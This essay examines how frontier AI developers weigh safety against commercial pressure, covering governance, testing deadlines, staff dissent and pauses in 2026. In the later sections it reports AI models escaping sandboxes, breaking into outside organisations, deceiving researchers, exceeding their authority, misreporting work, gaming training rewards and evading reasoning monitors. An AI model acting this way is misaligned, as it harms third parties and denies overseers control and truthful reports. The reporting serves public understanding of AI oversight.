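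Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion after its first day of trading, so a 2% stake would cost $26 billion. The $2 million rule therefore allowed far more people to sue once the company listed its shares. Someone worried about safety could buy enough shares to qualify, or several people could pool theirs. They would still have to persuade a judge that no sensible director could have made the decision they were challenging, and most shareholders have more reason to complain about too much caution than too little.

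A public benefit corporation must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its purpose. By default, Delaware doesn't require it to publish the report or use an outside standard. The company can give up the status if its board and a majority of voting shares agree, unless its charter makes this harder. xAI was a benefit corporation in Nevada until 2024, when it dropped the status without announcing it. CNBC discovered this more than a year later.

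OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty on paper, because Delaware's condition bars them from considering shareholders' returns when they make decisions about safety. The condition applies only if someone classifies a decision as a safety question. Releasing a dangerous model clearly is one, unlike setting a model's price, but a decision to spend less on testers so that the company can buy more chips could be classified either way.

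### DeepMind, Meta and xAI

DeepMind's founders tried to gain independence after selling their company. Google bought the British laboratory in 2014 and agreed to set up an ethics board, but never disclosed its members. The founders then spent years negotiating for a legal structure like those non-profits use, because they thought a single corporation shouldn't control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting the new structure.

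Google owned DeepMind and had covered its large losses, so the founders had little to bargain with except their willingness to leave. Google may also have reasonably objected to paying for research it wouldn't control. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, which brought DeepMind's research closer to Google's products.

Meta and xAI have no body comparable to Anthropic's trust. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, holds about 60% of its votes through shares that carry ten votes each. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, whose listing in June 2026 left Musk in control. Either man could delay a model for a year despite investors' objections, but he could also ignore a director who wanted a delay, because he can replace the board.

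Investors sometimes want more caution than a founder does. The Straits Times reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who tried to raise the subject at annual meetings. Voting power can help a careful founder resist impatient investors, but it can also let a careless one ignore investors' concerns. Anthropic's founders have to agree among themselves before using their voting power, which makes it less likely that one person's bad judgement will decide the matter.

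### Which powers have worked?

OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive against the wishes of the largest investor, but their decision lasted four days. The two state attorneys general had a more lasting effect by keeping the non-profit in control. Investors had wanted a simpler company without a non-profit in charge, and SoftBank had said it might halve a planned investment of up to $40 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of 2025. The outcome was a compromise, because OpenAI also removed the limits on how much its investors could earn.

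The attorneys general succeeded partly because OpenAI needed something from them by a deadline. They also owned no shares in the company, and Microsoft couldn't weaken them by hiring their staff. A safety committee or a trust lacks these advantages because it depends on the company for information and on the company's employees to carry out its decisions.

There is no publicly known case of OpenAI's safety committee halting a release, Anthropic's trust replacing a director over safety, or a shareholder winning a lawsuit because a frontier developer neglected its public benefit. These powers could still have an effect, because an executive who expects the committee to reject a risky plan may drop it. Outsiders would not know this had happened unless the committee kept minutes and someone published them.

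## What happens to review teams and to staff who object?

A safety committee can halt a dangerous release only if the company's testers had time to find the danger and their warning reached the committee. A company can get around its review team without abolishing it, by giving the team less time and letting managers ignore its advice.

### How a review team loses its effect

In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) uses the term "ethics suppression" for situations where ethical oversight formally exists but has little effect on decisions. It happens inside a company, unlike ethics washing, which concerns how the company looks to outsiders. A company that was sincere when it set up its review team may still stop listening to it once a rival starts to catch up.

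Frimpong describes five ways this can happen. The right-hand column shows what each might look like at Calder.

| Frimpong's term | What happens | At Calder |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced escalation capacity | Reviewers can give advice but can't change a decision | The safety committee recommends a month and the chief executive chooses ten days |
| Temporal compression | Faster development leaves less time for checks | The team retests only the cyber safeguards |
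| Strategic prioritisation | Speed and market position come first | The forecast for investors includes the launch date but no time for repairs |
| Organisational fragmentation | Several departments share responsibility, so nobody clearly has it | Legal, security and product staff each assume that another department checked the limit on new accounts |
| Institutional visibility without operational authority | The company publicises its reviewers' work but doesn't have to act on it | The public report praises the review team without mentioning the month it asked for |

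These terms are more useful as a list of things to check than as findings. Frimpong applied them to Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using public documents and press reports, without interviews or internal records, and one person did all the coding. Frimpong also chose companies that already had public controversies and faced strong competition, so the study can't show how common ethics suppression is or whether competition causes it. Microsoft had less visible conflict than Google or OpenAI, but Frimpong still treated it as an example of the danger, so it is hard to see what evidence would have counted against the theory.

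### What ethics staff said about their work

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Ali, Christin and colleagues, provides some first-hand evidence from an earlier period. It draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. The interviewees were mainly concerned with unfairness and similar harms, so their experience may differ from that of people who test frontier models for catastrophic risks.

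Most interviewees said their colleagues were friendly and wanted to help, but trouble began when a recommendation threatened a launch date. Product managers controlled the time and money, and ethics staff usually had no authority to require a change. One former engineer said that sometimes "no VP is willing to advocate for our team" when the team gets in the way of a launch. Managers could therefore leave an objection unaddressed without anyone deciding it was wrong.

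Product teams also had numerical targets, such as revenue or monthly users, while ethics staff struggled to measure the harm they were trying to prevent. An intern at one large company had to show that slowing some activity on its platform would lose the company less money than leaving the platform alone, but he never saw evidence that strong. Calder's testers would have the same problem, because nobody can list the attacks that a delay would prevent the way the finance director can list the sales it would lose.

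One intern had three bosses in three months. Ethics staff relied on personal relationships to get anything done, so with each reorganisation they could lose allies they had spent months winning over.

Some found ways around these obstacles. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams "make a better product". This probably works for faults that customers notice, but it's a poor argument for a safeguard that protects people who aren't customers. Getting involved early also helped. A team that consults its reviewers after training a model has little time left to change it, and is more likely to blame them for any delay.

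One man who had started the AI ethics work at his company left because he expected to find a serious problem just before a launch and have to become a whistleblower without any protection. Many interviewees thought speaking up was riskier for people from marginalised backgrounds. They cited Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google's ethics team in 2020 was widely reported.

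Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many declined, some because they had signed non-disclosure agreements or because their company's lawyers had advised them not to take part. The study may therefore have missed the people with the most serious complaints, though it may also have missed contented staff who saw no reason to be interviewed.

### One week to test GPT-4o

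The best-documented case of shortened testing is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. It was the company's first big chance to apply the safety framework it had published the previous December. According to a Washington Post investigation, OpenAI's leaders set the launch date, and testers squeezed the framework's evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees.

Three people familiar with the events said members of the safety team felt pressured to hurry. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three people said. William Saunders, an engineer who had left in February, described a wider pattern of safety work that was "rushed and not very solid" because of launch dates.

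OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners", though it recognised that the launch had been stressful. A member of the testing team said that a week had been enough to complete the tests but admitted that the timing was "squeezed". The team had rehearsed and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

He had also agreed with OpenAI's leaders in April that if the tests found anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This answers part of the criticism well, because OpenAI could have acted on a bad result without losing its launch date. But a fallback plan doesn't help with a danger that testers miss because they had only a week. The internal group that advised leaders on the results also had to work quickly, and the team had warned the group that its time would be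 limited.

Employees expected GPT-4o to pass, and the report doesn't claim that the hurry let a dangerous model through. The case is evidence that OpenAI's launch date determined how long the tests could take. The team member recalled saying "Let's not do it again," and OpenAI promised to allow more time in future. Customers also had to wait about three months after the launch for the full written assessment, OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), which came out on 8 August.

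### From six months to a few days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the testing, that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to test OpenAI's models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4, released in 2023, was tested for six months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one person then testing a new model, who called the change "reckless" and said "this is when we should be more cautious, not less".

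Some complaints were about the tests themselves. OpenAI had said it would customise models to see whether someone could make them more dangerous, for example by training them further on biology. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports a claim that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. Testers also sometimes examined an unfinished version of a model, which OpenAI continued to train before release.

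OpenAI answered that automated tests had sped up the work and that the unfinished versions were nearly identical to the final ones. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

The number of days is a crude measure of testing, since software can run thousands of questions through a model overnight. But automation helps less when testers have to invent a new kind of attack. Calder's testers got past Wren's safeguards by splitting a harmful request into small steps. Software could repeat that attack thousands of times, but somebody had to think of it first.

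By 2026, testing before launch was only part of the problem. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, long before any customer could use them, and a review team that sees a model a week before release can't prevent that kind of accident. OpenAI has since begun to monitor such tests, and its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that testers' findings can still stop a launch there. It is less clear how many days testers get when a release goes ahead.

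### The superalignment team's share of computing power

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led OpenAI's superalignment team, which was supposed to get a fifth of the company's 2023 computing power over four years but reportedly never got close to that.

The promise was less generous than it sounded because it covered a fixed amount of computing power. If OpenAI's capacity grew tenfold, a fifth of the 2023 total would be only 2% of the new total. The promise also had no yearly schedule, so a manager could refuse any particular request and say that the team would get its share later. This made it hard for the team to show that the company had broken its word. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

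Both leaders, Sutskever and Leike, resigned in May 2024. Sutskever had been absent from OpenAI since Altman returned as chief executive the previous November, so he had other reasons to leave. Leike blamed the company's priorities more directly, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", according to the Sun Journal.

OpenAI moved the team's work to other parts of the company. This can make sense because safety researchers may have more influence when they work beside the people building the models. But it also meant that no single team had a budget to compare with the promise.

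### What it costs to object

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares that "vest" after an agreed time, and anyone who leaves earlier normally loses the unvested shares. Suppose one of Calder's testers has $2 million in shares that vest in two months, and she thinks Wren is too dangerous to launch next week. She would lose the shares if she resigned in protest today, but by the time they vest, customers will have been using Wren for seven weeks.

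An employee keeps vested shares after leaving, but their value still depends on the company's success. NPR reports that when Anthropic listed its shares, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. Someone with the average holding of about $44 million could therefore have sold about $4.4 million of shares that day, leaving more than $39 million dependent on the share price.

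Owning shares can influence employees who aren't greedy. Anthropic matches shares that its employees pledge to charity, and an employee who has promised most of her wealth to a cause could see a fall in the share price as a loss to that cause.

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and warned that those who refused could lose shares that had already vested. The agreement was confidential, so people who signed couldn't explain their silence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign, although he thought refusing would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

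After Vox revealed the terms in May 2024, Altman said that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about them, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. But a threat can work even if the company never carries it out, because employees who sign don't find out whether it would have.

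Once those terms ended, former employees could criticise OpenAI but still couldn't reveal confidential information. In June 2024, several current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to exempt warnings about safety from their confidentiality agreements. Companies have good reasons to keep some things secret, such as details that could help an attacker. But a tester who can't reveal the test result that worries her won't persuade many people. Whistleblower laws can help, but they cover only some disclosures.

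Objecting can also hurt a career. Only a few companies build frontier models, so a tester who embarrasses one of them has few other places to do the same work. Some critics have done well anyway. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, co-founded an organisation that sets safety standards for AI companies. But both are experienced and have public reputations, and a junior tester might find it harder to do the same.

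### The staff letter of July 2026

Staff can reduce the risk of speaking out by doing it together. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI that automates its own development could improve faster than people can understand or control it. They also said every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

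The letter asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. It didn't ask any company to pause, and it didn't commit its signatories to anything.

The letter was also unusual as dissent because many bosses signed it. Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory among the signatories. An Anthropic employee took little risk by signing the same letter as the chief executive. The letter is better evidence that people throughout the industry wanted a way to slow down together than that staff were willing to defy their employers.

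The signatories didn't all want the same thing. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberately controlling the pace would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped any new rules wouldn't become excessive, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

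John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said the letter "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. Employees who worry privately may keep quiet because they think their colleagues disagree. A public list of more than a thousand names makes it easier for them to speak up, because it shows them that many colleagues agree and that everyone else has seen the list too.

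The letter's immediate results were mostly statements. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea, while Meta declined to comment. Altman said on the same day that the industry might have to control its pace. But Anthropic had already said in June that the world should have the option to slow down, so the letter didn't create that position. The letter asked only the American government to act, and in November the government was still resisting new limits on AI.

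### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 9 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His post had more than 115 million views within about a day.

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic combined, though some headlines said he had spent all three at Anthropic. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his first shares there would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which could benefit if customers left Anthropic, but he had criticised OpenAI just as publicly.

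Coxon told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that it would have to cut corners later if the race continued. His resignation is therefore evidence of what some people inside these companies believe, and of how strongly at least one of them believed it, but not that Anthropic had skipped a test or broken a rule. An internal reporting channel probably couldn't have satisfied him, because it exists to catch departures from a company's plan and he objected to the plan itself.

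Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, publicly agreed with much of what Coxon had said. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*. He also thought the company was trying its best and that the risk from present models was low.

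Few companies would tolerate a senior employee saying this, so Hubinger's reply counts in Anthropic's favour. But Anthropic itself says publicly that AI could be catastrophic, so an employee who agrees takes less risk than one who reveals that a particular model failed a test.

Three days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published his essay calling for the whole industry to slow down. An Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, describes the essay as a response to Coxon. Amodei had already signed the July letter, so Coxon may have influenced the essay's timing more than Amodei's views. However, the essay did include the new promise to accept embedded evaluators.

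It's harder to find any effect on the speed of development. The Los Angeles Times also reports that METR found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters to demand a ban on AI that builds its own successors.

### Can wealth and belief make staff freer to object?

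An employee who already has several million dollars doesn't need to fear losing her salary. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked there for years and presumably received their shares before leaving. On this view, Anthropic's listing gave thousands of people enough money to say what they think.

But those earlier resignations could equally show that people wait for their shares before they object. Telling which explanation is right would require knowing when each person first became worried. Money may also bias employees' judgement before it discourages them from speaking up. An employee with $39 million in company shares has a financial incentive to believe that the next model is safe, and she may never notice a conflict between her interests and her opinion.

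Belief in a company's mission can also affect whether staff object. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. People who took a job because they fear AI have a strong reason to speak up when a safeguard looks weak, but also a reason to keep quiet if they think criticism would help a less careful rival. Coxon said that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but believed nobody else would act responsibly, and that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China.

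The balance may change as a company grows. Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to preserve its concern for safety as its workforce passed 5,000. Anthropic replied that it remains true to its original vision. Former employees may be more critical than current ones, but they can also speak more freely.

Even if wealth frees people to object, it may mainly free them to leave. A worried employee who resigns can warn the public, as Coxon did, but can no longer take part in the company's next argument about a launch. If the employees most concerned about safety are also the most willing to quit, a company could face more criticism in public and less inside. Hubinger voiced many of the same fears without resigning, so he could still raise them with the people deciding whether to release the next model.

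## When have developers accepted a real cost for safety?

People who argue for a delay sometimes win. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped training runs, moved staff off products and held back models they could have sold. But a company may also pause because it benefits from pausing, and such a pause is weak evidence of what it will do when pausing would hurt it.

Calder cut Wren's retest short because a month's delay would cost it $45 million, while a 1 in 100 chance of an attack gave it an expected loss of only $10 million. Suppose another Calder model has just broken into a hospital's network, and staff raise their estimate to 5 in 100. Calder's expected loss from launching on time rises to $50 million, so it waits, though nobody there has become more conscientious. A pause after a public accident is therefore weak evidence of good motives, weaker than a pause that starts when nobody outside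 the company knows of a problem.

The table lists the main cases of 2026, mostly as the companies described them.

| Developer and date | Trigger | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Mythos Preview was learning to cheat in training | It discarded recent training and went back to an earlier version | Three days of training lost |
| Anthropic, April | Faulty training tasks | Changes to the tasks it used in training | About a month |
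| Anthropic, from April | Growing risk of attacks on its systems | Most new product features | Until early summer for most teams |
| Anthropic, spring | Mythos Preview's hacking ability | General release | Ordinary customers got Fable 5, which has safeguards, in June |
| OpenAI, July | Its models broke into Hugging Face | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run |
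| Anthropic, July | Claude had broken into three organisations | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and riskier training | Up to several weeks, longer for some training |
| OpenAI, August | Astra might have Critical hacking ability | Astra work that didn't meet new security rules | Until each project met them |
| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet | Training and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days |
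| OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped its authority in tests | Its October release | For good, though GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI first stopped research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then decided project by project what could restart. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for completing tasks) on models it meant to release. Smaller training runs continued while the largest stayed on hold.

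OpenAI said the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. It also shut down the unreleased model that had taken part in the attack. It probably gave up little by doing so, because OpenAI (2026) described the model as a research prototype that the company never intended to sell.

A purely selfish company would probably have paused too. The same weaknesses could have let a model damage OpenAI's own systems, and a second break-in would have made lawsuits and new laws more likely. Congress already had a proposal for an AI Kill Switch Act, described in an article that Rep. Lieu's office published.

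OpenAI also conceded in its technical report that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Its account of the breach says that a message board agents set up among themselves originated in training that began in May and June. OpenAI also described a new model that often kept looking for ways out of its sandbox, the closed environment it worked in, when older models would have stopped and gone back to the user. Customers pay for persistence because an agent that gives up easily is less useful, so developers have a commercial reason to encourage the trait that made these models hard to contain.

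The decision about Astra reflects better on OpenAI. On 6 August, its staff concluded that they couldn't rule out that Astra's hacking ability had reached the level OpenAI's safety framework calls "Critical". The company announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had defined "Critical" before it built the model, so a written rule seems to have changed what the company did.

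The government doesn't appear to have forced OpenAI to slow Astra's release. A White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios thought this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking ability. But the decision came 17 days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the breach, when ignoring its own framework would have been unusually embarrassing.

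When Astra went on sale in early September, OpenAI limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and warned other customers that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. These restrictions were a real commercial cost that continued after the pause ended.

OpenAI also published some evidence that Astra was safer than its predecessor. Researchers gave both models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. However, thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Astra as highly aware of when it is being evaluated, sometimes without saying so, so it may have behaved well partly because it recognised a test.

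The day after Astra's release, the AI critic Gary Marcus objected in *Pause OpenAI, now* (2026) that the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and concluded that OpenAI couldn't be trusted. Other specialists shared his serious complaint about monitoring. OpenAI had spent weeks extending its monitoring, then released a model on which one important kind of monitoring worked less well.

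In its announcements, OpenAI says only that "we" decided to pause, without naming an executive or a committee, so outsiders can't tell whether the safety committee demanded any of this or only heard about it.

### Eleven days in September

The August repairs weren't enough. About three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest training run, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI said it had contained the incident. The company stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 20 September and resumed both on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

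During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents got out of sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI said it found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors detecting them. But the company had already spent much of the summer securing these systems, and the number of remaining weaknesses suggests that it had restarted too soon in August.

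Russian experts interviewed for BFM.ru's *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили* (2026) doubted that OpenAI would really give time away to its rivals, and suspected that its pause was partly for publicity. They were right that it would be short, but in those 11 days OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. OpenAI's warning led to a corrected version that also protects other companies.

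OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A day earlier, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, had published the results of a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. The two organisations found several weaknesses, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this.

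Self-interest could explain this pause too. Since July, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Any of them might complain publicly or sue, and another accident would have added to their number.

### Why GPT-6.1 Astra never went on sale

Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks in tests. OpenAI described the faults more mildly in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), saying the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

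Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, called the delay a good decision in an interview in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026). She also described the leading developers as locked in a race and questioned whether the public could trust any of them while they had "a competitor breathing down their neck".

OpenAI had planned to release an improved Astra in October but released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for an improved model. If the extra $20 billion a year that OpenAI had reportedly told investors to expect had all depended on the new model, a seven-week delay would have cost roughly $2.7 billion in sales. That is a lot of money, but only about 0.2% of the $1.25 trillion valuation at which OpenAI was trying to raise funds. The true loss was probably smaller,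 because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and OpenAI had released two other new models the week before it cancelled the October release.

Canceling also made business sense, because customers would soon notice an agent that exceeded its authority and misreported what it had done.

The replacement makes OpenAI's standard harder to understand. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's tests of good behaviour, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some tests it was also better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. Poor reporting was one of the two faults that had led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1. These comparisons are with GPT-6, so GPT-6.2 may still have been much better than the cancelled GPT-6.1. OpenAI disclosed the results itself, and thezvi gives it some credit for that. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 while it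 was raising money and two days before Anthropic's shares began trading, and the published comparison doesn't show how much the extra weeks improved the model.

### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations, for defending computer systems, before there had been any public accident. On timing alone, that decision is stronger evidence of caution than OpenAI's summer pause.

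The restriction's cost to Anthropic is less clear. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026, and the restriction was in force for at least part of that quarter. A general release might have raised revenue further, but Anthropic was short of computing capacity and could use the machines a release would have needed to run older models instead.

Anthropic also had selfish reasons to be careful. If criminals had used Mythos to rob banks, Anthropic could have faced lawsuits and lost some of its best customers. It was already in court with the Pentagon and had little to gain from alarming the rest of the government. A model that its maker considers too dangerous for the public also attracts a lot of attention. These reasons don't show that the decision was insincere, but they do mean that a less scrupulous company might have made it too.

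In August, Anthropic revealed that it had built a model more capable than Mythos 5 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). The Next Web reports that the company has no plans to release it. Not releasing it could be another sacrifice for safety, but developers build some models purely for research, and an unreleased model can still help its developer build the next one.

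### What Anthropic stopped before and after July

The best evidence that a developer will make sacrifices for safety without public pressure comes from what Anthropic did before it knew about its break-ins. In February, staff noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to get a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and restarted from a version that hadn't learned these habits.

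By spring, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. In April it stopped changing its training tasks for about a month, rebuilt the system, and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. Some of these problems would have made the product worse, since a model that learns to cheat does customers' work badly. But Anthropic had also discovered that some runs were accidentally training models on their own private reasoning, which might teach a model to hide what it is thinking. Few customers would notice that fault, so commercial motives don't easily explain the effort to fix it.

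Anthropic later tested how much faulty tasks matter by training a model on 80 of them. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Models with ordinary training didn't behave as badly. If the result holds outside simulations, the month in April provided some protection.

The same spring, Anthropic's security team directed a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams paused most new features. Those engineers equaled only about 3% of the company's workforce that November, but the lost features probably cost more than their time. A selfish company would also have done much of this to protect its models, its most valuable property, from theft.

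Anthropic published these details on 31 August, a month after admitting to the break-ins, when it had an obvious reason to mention its earlier caution. The spring effort also missed the most important danger of that summer. Casar pointed out that the first break-in, in April, went unnoticed for about three months, until Anthropic began a search two days after OpenAI's disclosure. He saw no evidence that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. Anthropic conceded that it had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other companies.

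Anthropic's response looks much like OpenAI's. It stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and paused riskier training for several weeks. By the end of August the tests were running again under stricter rules and most of the training had resumed. Carrying on had become unattractive because Anthropic had just admitted to three break-ins, and because Britain's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during another test.

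### Meta's delay

Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. His voting control and Meta's advertising profits made a delay easier for him to approve than for most of his rivals.

His statement is weaker evidence than OpenAI's test results or Anthropic's account of its training because it gives outsiders much less to check. The delay also helped his implied argument that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, which is easier to claim if companies already hold back dangerous models on their own.

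### Timing, length and rivals

Two of the nine cases in the table followed attacks on other organisations that the developer knew about, and the September pause followed an escape that OpenAI said it had contained. The other six began before the model or fault was known to have hurt anybody outside the company, so developers have not acted only after disasters. But both of OpenAI's broad halts to training came after a model had escaped, while most of the earlier measures set training back a few days, delayed product features or limited who could use a model.

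All the pauses with known dates were short. OpenAI's largest run restarted 38 days after the company admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach, and the September pause lasted less than two weeks. Anthropic moved engineers for longer, but it kept training and selling models throughout.

OpenAI's rivals didn't wait when it paused. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's August pause with Meta's haste, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's September pause began. There is little sign that Meta or Anthropic gained much from the pauses. OpenAI reportedly told investors that its growth had sped up after Astra's launch, while Anthropic's slowed in the third quarter. In November, OpenAI said GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. The lost training time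 might still affect OpenAI's later models.

The summer pauses overlapped, which may partly explain why developers lost little by them. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down because each had had an accident, so each paused while a close competitor was doing the same. Calder, too, would have lost far less by waiting if its rival had also waited. None of the cases from 2026 involved a danger that would take a year to fix while a close rival carried on.

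## What could change the incentives?

A developer is most tempted to cut corners when a danger would take many months to fix and a close rival won't wait. Calder would have decided differently if it had stood to lose less by waiting or more by launching. Had those losses been closer in size, proof that its rival was also waiting would have changed its decision too. Outside evaluators, laws, insurers and agreements between companies could each bring about some of these changes.

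### Six outsiders inside Anthropic

Outside evaluation mainly changes the reputational incentive. If customers can read an independent account of what a company did, a careless developer can't match a careful one's reputation just by publishing the same statements. The account may also persuade rivals that the company is keeping its agreements with them.

Evaluators can do this only if they are free to publish what they find. METR, which had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, published another review on 20 October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called their work "relatively lightweight" because they had seen only the internal version of Anthropic's August report. The terms allowed Anthropic to redact or veto the review. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions.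 But even an unused veto gives evaluators a reason to soften their wording, and the public might never hear of a review that a company had blocked.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. Yet on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people quoted in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story published by The Indian Express. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve whole reports.

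The companies feared that evaluators would pass secrets to rivals, so they discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working inside two laboratories at once. Both measures would protect secrets, but staff may say less to an evaluator when a colleague is listening, and limiting evaluators to one company at a time would require more of them when few people have the skills.

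On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees now had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluator.

| Tier | What evaluators can see | What they can publish | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | What they need for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks |
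| Second | More information | Anything, except for redactions that they can publicly dispute | Nobody named so far |
| Third | Nearly everything an employee working on risk can see | Much the same as the second tier | METR |

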